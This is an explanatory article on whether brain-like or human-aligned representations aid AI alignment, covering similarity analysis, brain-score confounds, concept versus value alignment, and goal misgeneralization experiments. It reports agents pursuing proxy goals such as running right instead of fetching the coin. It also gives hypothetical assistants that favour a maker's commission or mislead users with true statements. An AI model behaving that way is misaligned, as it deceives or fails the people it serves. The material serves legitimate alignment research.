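# Do brain-like or human-aligned representations help with AI alignment?

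## Representations, concepts and goals

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In many alignment methods, people rate a system's answers, and developers train the system to give more of the highly rated ones. Some researchers instead train models so that their internal representations resemble those of human brains, or match human judgments about which things are alike. They argue that the resulting systems will be safer.

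The idea draws on cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, where researchers had long compared one mind with another, or a brain with a computer model, for their own purposes. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey with more than thirty contributors from these fields, defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. In practice, this usually means how closely the systems agree on which items are similar and which are different, and researchers usually report it as a correlation.

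### What a representation is

A representation is the internal pattern that a brain or model uses to encode something, and it is more similar to the patterns for some things than for others. In a brain, the pattern is activity across many neurons. Researchers record it with implanted electrodes or, without surgery, with fMRI, a type of brain scan that tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity. In a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, the pattern is a list of numbers. The network passes an input, such as a picture of a cat, through layers of simple arithmetic units, and each layer turns it into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers.

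A pattern of activity that changes with a stimulus may not represent what a researcher thinks it does. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) use the toy example of an experimenter who shows someone apples, records the brain's response and notes which apples the person eats. The evidence that the response represents ripeness is stronger if the response carries information about ripeness (sensitivity), varies with little else (specificity), stays the same when other features such as the wrapping change (invariance), and feeds into the decision to eat (functionality). They quantify the first three. Sensitivity, for instance, is I(s; r) / H(s), where H(s) is the uncertainty about ripeness s before the response is observed, and I(s; r) is the part of that uncertainty that the response r removes. A value of 1 means an observer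 could determine ripeness from the response without error.

If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red, the experimenter can't tell a response to redness from a response to ripeness without finding apples that stay green when ripe. Anyone who studies a neural network with a narrow set of pictures has the same problem.

Pohl and colleagues' account covers only representations that carry information about the state of the world. It excludes representations of goals, since a person can want a ripe apple whether or not there is one. This matters because alignment is largely about goals, and the standard tools for comparing representations were developed around perception.

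### From patterns to a table of similarities

A brain region may yield thousands of recording points and a network layer a few hundred values, and the points don't correspond to the values. Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids this problem by comparing relations between items. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes the procedure for brains. The experimenter shows a participant a set of pictures, estimates one activity pattern per picture for a given region, and computes a distance between each pair of patterns, commonly 1 minus their correlation. The distances form a square table with a row and a column for each picture. For a network, the researcher feeds in the same pictures and builds a table from the layer's values in the same way.

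The size of the table depends only on the number of pictures, as *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) points out, so a brain and a network of any size give tables of the same shape. Researchers then correlate the two tables, using only the half above or below the diagonal because both halves contain the same values. *Brains on Beats* (2016) compared part of the brain's temporal lobe with eight layers of a network in this way. In an early use of the method, Kriegeskorte and colleagues found matching structure in the visual cortex of monkeys, recorded with electrodes, and of humans, recorded with fMRI.

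Researchers can also build a similarity table without a brain scanner, by asking people to rate how alike two things are or to pick the odd one out of three pictures.

Suppose that people rate three pairs on a scale from 0 to 1, and that two models give these similarities for the same pairs:

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| dog–car | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
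| cat–car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Model A's numbers differ from the human ones but fall in the same order, so its rank correlation with people is 1. Model B ranks cat–car first, then cat–dog, then dog–car. Its ranks differ from the human ranks by 1, 1 and 2, and the squared differences add up to 6. With n = 3 pairs, Spearman's formula for rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), gives 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. A network that relied on backgrounds could produce numbers like Model B's if its photographs of cats and cars mostly showed streets.

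The score depends on the choice of correlation. Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the numbers as well as their order, gives 0.96 for Model A and −0.13 for Model B. Three items are also far too few for a real study, because they make only three pairs, and a model that ordered those pairs at random would match people perfectly one time in six. Fifty items would make 1,225 pairs.

### Brain-like, human-aligned and human-like

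A model has brain-like representations when its internal patterns match or predict recorded neural activity. A brain score measures how well they predict that activity. A model's representations are human-aligned when it represents as similar the things that people judge to be similar, whether or not its internal patterns resemble brain activity. Human-like behaviour concerns only a model's outputs, such as giving the same answers as people or mislabelling the same photographs.

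A neural network can sort objects that look like animals, such as a cow-shaped mug, as people do and still differ from their visual cortex. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, recorded people's brain responses to such objects through electrodes on the scalp. The earliest responses closely resembled those to pictures of animals. Signals that reflected what the object really was were weaker and came later. Standard image-recognition networks, in which signals run one way from input to output, lack this bias. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues had reported in 2019 that the visual pathway represents whether an object looks like an animal over whether it is one, "unlike human behavior and deep neural networks", in the words of their title.

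In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) induced the bias in networks, but only by training them explicitly on lookalike objects. Other training schedules failed to produce it. Training a household robot this way would make its vision more brain-like but probably worse at telling cow-shaped mugs from cows.

Measures of how closely models resemble humans also disagree beyond the mug example. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein et al., 2024) compared 80 vision models on 69 measures of similarity to humans or other primates. The measures agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.198. The top two models on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that averages neural and behavioural scores, ranked 71st and 75th on the neural scores alone.

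Similar behaviour is weak evidence that two systems have similar representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to sorting programs, where quicksort and bubblesort put a list in the same order by quite different steps. A difference in behaviour is more informative, since it implies a difference in either the representations or the way the systems turn them into outputs.

### Sharing concepts and sharing values

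Concept alignment means that a system divides up a situation using the same concepts as the person it serves. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concept Alignment* that matching representations suggest this but don't guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to attach the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. As long as every wolf stands in snow, its labels match the ones people would give.

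They also give an example involving two people, in which a young child watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child believes the tall glass holds more because the child does not yet have the adult's concept of volume. Both may want to divide the juice fairly and still disagree about which division is fair.

A value-aligned system pursues what people want or endorse, which is different from understanding what that is. An observer can mistake a difference in concepts for a difference in values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine someone standing in a bike lane without noticing it. An observer who assumes that she has noticed might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. In their longer example, Alice would much rather buy coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food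 place. She goes to the fast-food place because the bakery is in a courtyard and she does not know that she could reach it through an unlocked building. A system that infers preferences from behaviour and assumes that Alice knows about this route will infer that she prefers the fast-food place.

An AI and a person can also differ only in their values. A shopping assistant might know exactly which coffee Alice wants but order another because its maker earns a commission on it. It would categorize coffees just as she does, and its table of similarities could match hers perfectly.

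### How strong a claim

Human-like representations might be sufficient for alignment, meaning any system that had them would be aligned. They might be necessary, meaning no system could be aligned without them. Or they might only make alignment easier or more likely.

The main proponents of representational alignment do not claim it is sufficient. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) calls it "a helpful (although not sufficient) factor". The shopping assistant shows why this caution is justified. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of how researchers use the term "value alignment", gives a broader reason: values are abstract and change over time, and it is very doubtful that any single mechanism could deal with all the difficulties.

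Sucholutsky and Griffiths write in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?* that representational alignment is a prerequisite for value alignment, and the paper about Alice, on which both also worked, has "prerequisite" in its title. Yet both contributed to the survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues, which states that representational alignment is neither a prerequisite for aligned outputs nor a guarantee of them. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a system can produce the right outputs without valuing what people value. Representational alignment could therefore be necessary for value alignment but not for aligned outputs.

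Even so, the example of Alice doesn't show that sharing people's concepts is a strict prerequisite. In the simulations of Rane and colleagues, the system that reads her correctly keeps the true map of the town rather than adopting her incomplete one, and jointly infers what she wants and what she believes about the streets. It needs a model of her concepts but doesn't need to have them as its own, so a system whose representations were quite unlike ours might manage it. The example does support the claim that a system must be able to work out the concepts behind people's choices, and sharing those concepts is one way to do that.

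In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap by neuroscientists and AI researchers, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) claim only that the brain may help make AI safer. They look to the brain because humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and because people also cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore the world safely and cooperate. They assess seven proposals, from simulating whole brains to inferring what the brain's learning system rewards. Two directly concern representations. The first is to copy how sensory systems encode the world, so that AI is harder to fool, and the second is to train existing AI models further on brain data. They want developers to copy selectively, since people also wage war and favour their own kind. They concede that nobody has yet clearly shown that brain data brings a benefit directly relevant to safety.

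### The case in four premises

At the strength of "helpful", the case for the approach needs four premises:

1. Researchers can produce human-like or brain-like representations in a model, and can measure how close the likeness is.
2. The likeness brings benefits that the model would otherwise lack.
3. Some of those benefits concern the goals that a system pursues, and not only its perception.
4. The benefits last as AI systems improve, and they are worth what they cost.

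Brain-like or human-aligned representations are easier to produce than to measure. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that most vision models in one study matched human similarity judgments poorly without modification, but that a simple learned transformation of their representations could improve the match using far fewer resources than training a model from scratch. Measurement is more contested, and *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) proposes judging models against the pattern of similarity between one brain and another.

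Sucholutsky and Griffiths list better generalization, learning from fewer examples, robustness, easier interpretation and value alignment as benefits of human-like representations. But greater similarity to humans doesn't always help. When they compared 491 vision models on learning from a single example, the models most and least like humans did better than those in between.

The step from perception to goals matters most for safety. Wynn and colleagues give the example of a household robot that is penalized for stealing candy. Its owner hopes it will also avoid other acts the owner considers harmful, without having to try each one. Which acts it avoids depends on which acts it represents as similar to stealing candy. In their experiments, the table of similarities served as a kernel, a function that determines how a learner generalizes. Agents whose tables were closer to the human one learned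 people's value judgments faster and made fewer harmful choices. Human judgments also set the reward, so the results concern how quickly an agent learns values when its reward is already based on them.

Evidence is mixed on whether models stay brain-like as they improve. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that better-performing language and vision models have more brain-like representations, although they weren't trained to. The correlation between brain-likeness and scores on Chatbot Arena, where people judge conversations, was 0.73. If that holds in general, developers may not need to train for brain-likeness. But Ahlert and colleagues cite 2023 work by Linsley and colleagues in which models that classified images more accurately tended to match a high-level visual region of the brain less well.

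Cost matters most for brain data. People's choices and ratings are cheap to collect at scale, and Mineault and colleagues think neural recordings are worth using only when they provide information that behaviour cannot, or more information per dollar. Developers would have to pay for human-like representations if alignment required them, but representations that merely help have to compete with cheaper methods, especially training on people's ratings of a system's outputs.

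## What a similarity score shows about shared concepts

A language model gets a high brain score when its internal activity predicts a person's brain activity, for example as she listens to a story. Whether the score shows that the model has our concepts, and understands the story much as she does, depends on how researchers compute it and on what else could produce a high one.

### How researchers compute a brain score

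Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) used a typical procedure in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*. They used fMRI recordings of six people who read and listened to the same radio stories. The scanner measured each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, about every two seconds. They also fed the stories to several language models, extracted the 768 numbers that each layer produced for each word, and combined these into one list of numbers per measurement. Because blood flow responds slowly, they predicted each measurement from six successive lists, covering about 12 seconds.

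The researchers next fitted a linear map for each voxel, which predicts the voxel's activity as a weighted sum of the model's numbers. Six lists of 768 numbers require 4,608 weights, but there were only 3,737 readings to fit them to, so ordinary fitting could reproduce the noise in those readings and fail on new ones. The researchers therefore used ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller.

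They then used the map to predict 291 readings left out of the fitting, and correlated the predictions with the recordings. Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the recordings contain noise. To allow for this, the researchers estimated a noise ceiling by predicting one participant's activity from the other participants' activity, and divided the model's correlation by it. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.2 with a voxel's activity, and predictions from other participants' activity correlate at 0.4, the model's score for that voxel is 0.5. The overall score is an average over voxels, regions and participants.

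Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) point out in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that the original form of the method puts no limit on which of a network's units the map can use to explain which part of the brain. One unit could account for thousands of cells. A high score therefore shows that a weighted sum can extract information from the model that correlates with brain activity, but the model itself may not use that information.

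### From a good prediction to a shared mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers often draw a stronger conclusion than their data allow. They reconstruct the reasoning in published papers as an argument: if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do; this model correlates; therefore it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but they reject its first premise because very different mechanisms can produce the same results. Their example is two mantelpiece clocks that look identical, one clockwork and one digital. Each predicts the other perfectly, but taking one apart would teach you nothing about how the other works.

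They think researchers can defend only the reverse conditional, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. Inferring from the correlation that the model does what humans do commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

Guest and Martin also find that researchers don't apply the original conditional consistently. If it were true, a model that did not do what humans do could not correlate with human data. But image networks misread adversarial images, where a change too small for people to notice can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers who see this conclude that the network needs different training or a different design, not that it never correlated with human data.

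A high brain score can be evidence that a model organizes the world as the brain does, though it isn't proof. The strength of this evidence depends on how often models that work differently from the brain also score well. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model organizes the world as the brain does, and that 90% of models that do so score highly. A high score raises the chance to 69% if only 10% of other models score highly, but only to 27% if 60% of them do.

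### High scores from the wrong features

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Dujmović and colleagues in which a network with a plainly unhuman strategy matched a brain well. The experimenters added a small patch of pixels to photographs of objects, in a position that indicated the object's category, and the network learned to classify the photographs by the patch. The experimenters then compared the network's similarity table with one from macaque inferotemporal cortex, a region that supports object recognition. When the patches were in similar positions for categories that the monkeys' brains represented as similar, the network matched the brain about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs. Other arrangements of the patches lowered the match.

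The patches are a confound, a feature that varies along with the one that matters. Ordinary photographs contain confounds too. People recognize objects mainly by shape, so they see a cat when a cat's outline is filled with elephant skin. Image networks have often relied on texture instead. Because real cats have both the shape and the fur, a network's texture features could predict the brain's responses to shape. Bowers and colleagues offer this only as a possibility. Some newer networks rely on shape, but they could still use other confounds.

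The scores also rested on little data. When Bowers and colleagues wrote, the Brain-Score benchmark's results for inferotemporal cortex came from five studies that used three monkeys in total and two very similar sets of images. They cite a study by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam that used new images and found a much weaker correspondence between networks and the human visual system. For unfamiliar objects, no layer of any network in that study matched the brain well.

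Some networks may score well simply because their activity varies in many independent ways. In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) measured the effective dimensionality of 568 network layers. Effective dimensionality is roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's activity varies. For three units, it is close to 1 if they always rise and fall together, and 3 if they vary independently and equally. Layers with higher effective dimensionality were better at predicting activity in monkey inferotemporal cortex and in a human region that supports object recognition. This held even among untrained networks.

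Their simulations suggest why. A layer that varies in only one way can predict brain activity only if that happens to be the right way. A layer that varies in many ways probably includes some that match, so it would tend to predict better even if the brain's own representation were simple.

Bowers and colleagues think this work gives reason to doubt brain scores, since a network could score highest without processing images as the brain does. Elmoznino and Bonner see richness as a strength, and in their tests richer layers were also better at learning 50 new object categories from 50 pictures each. The two readings are compatible, because richness can be useful without being specifically human. Richness also doesn't explain every difference in scores. Another group found no link between dimensionality and brain prediction across networks with very different architectures. Elmoznino and Bonner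 reply that the measure isn't comparable across architectures and that the other group computed it differently.

Language models provide a clearer case. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, an essay for the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, Toneva (2026) describes models trained only on written text that predict activity in auditory cortex, including regions that process low-level features of speech. Words with more letters tend to have more sounds when spoken, and the models' information about word length was enough to predict the brain's response to those sounds. When Toneva's group found and disrupted that information in a model, the model could no longer predict activity there.

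Oota, Toneva and colleagues used a similar approach to check several brain regions. They predicted a model's activity from a simple feature, subtracted the prediction, and recomputed the brain score from what remained. Removing the number of letters from BERT, a text model, cut its score by 80–100% in early visual regions when people were reading, but by at most 20% in the later language regions, which process both written and spoken language. After low-level features were removed, text models kept most of their score in those later regions, while speech models, which had also scored well there, fell to chance.

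The text models therefore seem to share something with the brain's language regions beyond the length and sound of words. The experiment doesn't show what that is, and Oota and colleagues leave higher-level features, such as emotion, to future work. An uncorrected score can be misleading, since the speech models scored high in the same regions for reasons unrelated to meaning.

### What the defenders reply

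Doerig and colleagues call the modelling of brains and behaviour with neural networks neuroconnectionism. They defend it with an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists protect a core of assumptions while they test and revise the hypotheses around it. When planets strayed from their predicted orbits, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before they considered giving up Newton's laws. Similarly, a network's failure on adversarial images shows that this network lacks something, and researchers can use the failure to build a better one. Doerig and colleagues would judge the programme by whether it keeps making new predictions that prove correct.

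They also accept that different mechanisms can give the same results, so they require a match at several levels, from behaviour to neural activity, and ideally under some of the brain's physical constraints, such as its limits on energy use.

This is a reasonable defence of neural networks as tools for studying the brain, but it is much less helpful to someone who wants to rely on a particular model's concepts. A neuroscientist can learn from a mismatch and improve the next model, but a developer needs to know whether the current one shares a concept before using it.

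Causal tests give better evidence than correlations do. One kind disrupts a feature inside a model, as Toneva's group did. In another, researchers use a network to design a picture that should strongly activate a chosen neuron or brain region, then show it to an animal or a person. If the network relies on texture where the brain responds to shape, a picture with exaggerated texture should fail to produce the response. The test only works if the new items separate the two features. For example, if researchers used a text model to pick ordinary sentences that should excite the auditory cortex, the prediction would succeed for the wrong reason, because the sentences would have both many letters and many sounds.

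Bowers and colleagues want researchers to go back to controlled experiments, which vary one feature at a time. They borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, an experiment that is very likely to refute a model if the model is wrong in the relevant respect. The cat with elephant skin is a severe test of whether a network recognizes objects by shape, but a brain score averaged over thousands of ordinary photographs is not.

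*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes keeping the benchmarks but requiring a model to match both behaviour and internal representations, up to the noise ceiling of careful recordings. A model that beat all its rivals but reached only half the ceiling would fail. So would the text models that Oota and colleagues tested, which fell short of the ceiling even in the language regions. Requiring an internal match would also rule out the digital clock. But any such test covers only the items researchers choose to include.

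### Two concepts that agree on every test

Suppose a person's concept of deception is deliberately leading someone to believe something false, and a system's concept is deliberately stating something false. Researchers compare the two on 1,000 scenes in which a used-car seller either lies about a crash or admits it.

| Scene | Person | System | In the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller denies a crash that happened | deception | deception | yes |
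| The seller admits the crash | no deception | no deception | yes |
| The seller says truthfully that she has never crashed the car, knowing that the previous owner did | deception | no deception | no |
| A novelist writes, in a novel, that a car crashed, though no such crash happened | no deception | deception | no |

For both the person and the system, any two lies are alike, any two admissions are alike, and a lie differs from an admission, so their similarity tables match exactly. If the person's brain activity followed her concept, a linear map from the system's representation would predict that activity up to the noise ceiling, including on held-out scenes, because those would also be lies and admissions. Their behaviour would match too, so the system would pass the stricter test. Testing another 10,000 scenes of the same kind would give the same results.

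The person would group the seller who misleads by making a true statement with the liars, while the system would group her with the honest sellers. An assistant that avoided only what the system classifies as deception could therefore mislead its users with true statements.

This example is simplified. A more varied set of scenes would rule out more of the concepts a system might have, and real systems rarely match people perfectly. But variety helps only if it includes cases where the likely alternatives give different answers, and researchers have to think of those alternatives first. Holding out items at random doesn't provide such cases, because the held-out items usually share the confounds of the items used for fitting.

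### Harm, consent and deception

The brain-score studies described above measure how well models match the brain on other things. In one of the main image sets behind the Brain-Score results, monkeys saw objects such as cars, fruits and animals against unrelated backgrounds. The radio stories are closer to human concerns, and some may well include a lie or an injury. But the score is averaged over a test portion of about ten minutes, so a model could misrepresent the story's only act of deception and still score almost as high.

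Other work comes closer to the concepts that matter for safety. Wynn and colleagues' agents learned people's value judgments, and one experiment used fMRI recordings of people making moral judgments. But a model might match such judgments well without having the concepts behind them. For example, someone can judge two acts equally wrong for different reasons, one because it injures a person and the other because it was done without the person's permission.

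A more direct test would use cases in which a concept and its usual signs don't occur together. For harm, these might include a surgeon who cuts a patient open and a nurse who quietly withholds a drug. For consent, they might include a patient who signs a form in a language she can't read. Researchers could compare how people and a model group these cases, then alter the feature that appears to encode consent in the model and see whether its judgments change as expected.

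Brain recordings might help where people's judgments don't reveal which concept they are using, but a confound would also be hardest to spot in those cases. Toneva says her group caught the word-length problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well, and they know far less about how the brain represents consent.

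## How shared concepts could help a system learn the intended goal

Suppose a developer has a system that groups situations as people do, even in difficult cases such as the surgeon's cut or the signature of a patient who can't read the form. Proponents of representational alignment expect such a system to learn people's goals better than other systems would from the same examples. Their argument has three steps:

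1. Examples never fix a goal completely, because any set of rated actions or rewarded outcomes fits more than one goal.
2. A learner extends the examples to new cases by its own sense of similarity.
3. A learner that shares people's sense of similarity will therefore extend the examples as people would.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a simple video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. A generator made new levels automatically, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a few. But in every training level the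 coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

The agent learned to play well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, it still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. The researchers had rewarded the right thing throughout, but getting the coin and going right earned the same points in every training level, so the agent could not learn from the points which goal was intended. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity.

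A low score alone doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal, because it might just be incompetent. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward and if it were following a fixed routine. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the agent still scores badly, its goal has misgeneralized. In a small grid test, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that a path leading competently to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. For a path from a program that had memorized its moves and got stuck, the probability was 7%. The calculation needs a list of every goal an agent might have, so it quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

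In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the CoinRun game in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose randomly between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably ran into most of its coins by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the part of their agent that estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the estimate was highest just before the wall. The part that chose moves had learned to go right, even though the part that estimated reward had learned to give the highest estimates near the wall.

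### Would human concepts have helped?

A person playing CoinRun would probably go for the coin, because coins are worth collecting in many other games. But a table of which scenes look alike might not contain this knowledge of what game designers reward. Someone who saw only the training levels and the points might reasonably conclude the aim was to finish the level.

Similarity matters more directly in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent extended its goal by colour, going to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which exclude cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem.

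Since people group objects mainly by shape, a learner with human-like representations would probably have chosen the red line. That would be the right choice if the trainer wanted lines, but not if the trainer wanted something yellow. A system that shares people's sense of similarity guesses as most people would, and its guess is good only when the trainer's goal follows the way people usually group things.

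This kind of ambiguity has other remedies, the simplest of which is more varied training. Langosco and colleagues' agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept using the location as a guide until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large region.

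A developer also has to suspect that the coin's position is the problem before varying it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a method that automatically searches for training situations, favouring those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In these situations, pursuing the wrong goal tends to score poorly. But the search can only find situations that the developers' level generator can produce.

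Armstrong and colleagues, at the company Aligned AI, let a person settle the ambiguity. Their proprietary algorithm used images from 50 new levels, without any reward from those levels, to produce two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right. A person could then pick the intended goal from two pictures. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for a version that pursued both goals because nobody had chosen between them. The paper presents this as a solution to goal misgeneralization, although the better agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

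This remedy also depends on shared concepts. A person can choose between a coin and the end of a level because people understand both. If the algorithm's candidate goals had been odd combinations of pixels, people would have found the pictures much harder to judge.

Human-like representations would therefore be most useful for ambiguities that nobody has thought to remove by varying the training or asking a question.

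### Extending a goal by the learner's own similarity

There is now direct evidence that a network extends a goal according to which things it represents as similar. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes. They then gave each agent pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first.

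The agents mostly chose consistently between unfamiliar objects, though nothing in training required them to. In about 90% of held-out pairs, giving each object a single score for each agent correctly predicted which of the two objects that agent would reach more often.

Brown and Young then modelled how training produces these preferences. In the simplest case, an agent that starts with no preferences learns to seek one goal object g. The value that it then gives to another object x is

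value of x = value of g × sim(x, g) / sim(g, g)

where sim is a measure of similarity that the researchers infer from the agents' choices. Suppose that sim(g, g) is 1 for a red cross, that a blue cross has a similarity of 0.8 to it and a red ring 0.3, and that training gives the red cross a value of 10. The blue cross then gets a value of 8 and the red ring 3, so an agent that finds both will usually go to the blue cross.

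Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour, unlike the maze agent that preferred the yellow gem, even though both groups of researchers trained neural networks on pictures of mazes with the same learning algorithm. Developers therefore can't assume that a network will treat particular things as similar just because of the general kind of system it is.

When Brown and Young trained an agent on one object and then on another, it continued to value features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's other feature. A system that acquired human-like representations late in training might therefore keep preferences it had learned before then. The experiments were small, with one kind of network, one kind of maze and one training run per agent.

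In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in language models. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, and trained four other models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then measured how much training on one value changed a model's choices in scenarios that involved the others. A score of 0.5 meant that the model now followed the other value in half of the cases where it previously hadn't.

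To predict these changes, the researchers recorded a model's internal activity when it gave answers that supported a value and when it gave answers that opposed it, and used the difference to represent the value. The similarity between two values' representations correlated at 0.45 with how far training on one value spread to the other. The similarity between the values' written descriptions, measured with a standard text-comparison program, correlated at only 0.05. No similarity measure could have reached a correlation above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect a second more than training on the second affects the first.

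This kind of spread can surprise developers. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a model's internal representations can give some warning of such effects. But they didn't collect people's judgments of which values are alike, so the results don't show whether values in a model with more human-like representations would spread in ways closer to what people expect.

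### Calculating the value of a new action

Wynn and colleagues describe mathematically how differences in representations lead to differences in learned values. Their learner uses Gaussian process regression, which predicts a new action's rating as a weighted sum of the ratings it already has. The weights come from the learner's table of similarities.

Suppose that a person has rated two actions y0 and y1, and that the learner has to predict the rating of a third. In the simplified case that Wynn and colleagues analyse:

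- c_g is the new action's similarity to each of the two rated actions;
- c_p is the similarity of the two rated actions to each other;
- s is the variance, which serves as an action's similarity to itself.

Since the new action is equally similar to both rated actions, each rating gets the same weight, w. The method requires s·w + c_p·w = c_g, so w = c_g / (s + c_p). The predicted rating is therefore

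c_g(y0 + y1) / (s + c_p).

A higher c_g makes the prediction follow the known ratings more strongly. A higher c_p makes the prediction more cautious, because two ratings of nearly the same action provide little more information than one.

Say that a person rates taking money from a friend's wallet at −2 and taking sweets from a shop at −1, on a scale where 0 is neutral. The new action is taking a parcel from a neighbour's doorstep. With s = 1 and c_p = 0.5, the prediction is −3 / 1.5 = −2 times c_g:

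| Learner | c_g | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Groups the new action with the thefts, as the person does | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Sees only a slight resemblance | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Sees the new action as an opposite of the thefts | −0.2 | +0.4 |

All three learners received the same ratings and calculated correctly. The second learner disapproves only mildly of stealing the parcel, so it might still do it if the alternatives looked worse. The third learner wrongly approves of the theft, perhaps because it represents the parcel mainly as a delivery and groups taking it with helpful errands.

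Misjudging how similar the rated actions are to each other matters less. If the first learner keeps c_g at 0.6 but lowers c_p from 0.5 to 0.1, it predicts −1.64 instead of −1.2, an error of 0.44. Lowering c_g by the same 0.4, as the second learner does, gives an error of 0.8. Wynn and colleagues similarly conclude that it is especially important for a learner to share people's sense of how new cases relate to the ones it has learned from.

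Their calculation compares the learner with an ideal learner that uses the person's table of similarities, not with the person's actual rating of the new action. The ideal learner's prediction can differ from that rating, because people may find two actions very alike and still judge them differently. For example, someone might take the parcel indoors to keep it out of the rain and hand it over that evening. If the person's table gave this a similarity of 0.6 to the thefts, because each involves picking up something that belongs to someone else, a learner with exactly that table would predict a rating of −1.2 for this kind act.

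The third step of the argument therefore also depends on the assumption that people's ratings mostly follow the similarities in the table. Wynn and colleagues' experiments help to test this assumption.

### Experiments with simulated and human ratings

Wynn and colleagues first ran simulations in which they gave each of 50 imaginary actions a moral score between −3 and 3 and computed the table of similarities from the scores. They then made the table less accurate by replacing some scores with random ones and recomputing it. Agents with more accurate tables earned more reward and chose fewer immoral actions. Across more than 2,300 runs, the correlation between the table's accuracy and the average reward was between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on the learning method. When the table was inaccurate enough, agents did worse than a standard method that learns about each action separately.

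These simulations are a weak test because two actions are already alike in the table when their moral scores are close. An agent that learns that one action scores 3 can therefore tell which others score nearly 3. Adding random scores gradually removes this information, so it is unsurprising that the agents got worse. The simulations mainly confirm that the learning methods behave as the formula predicts.

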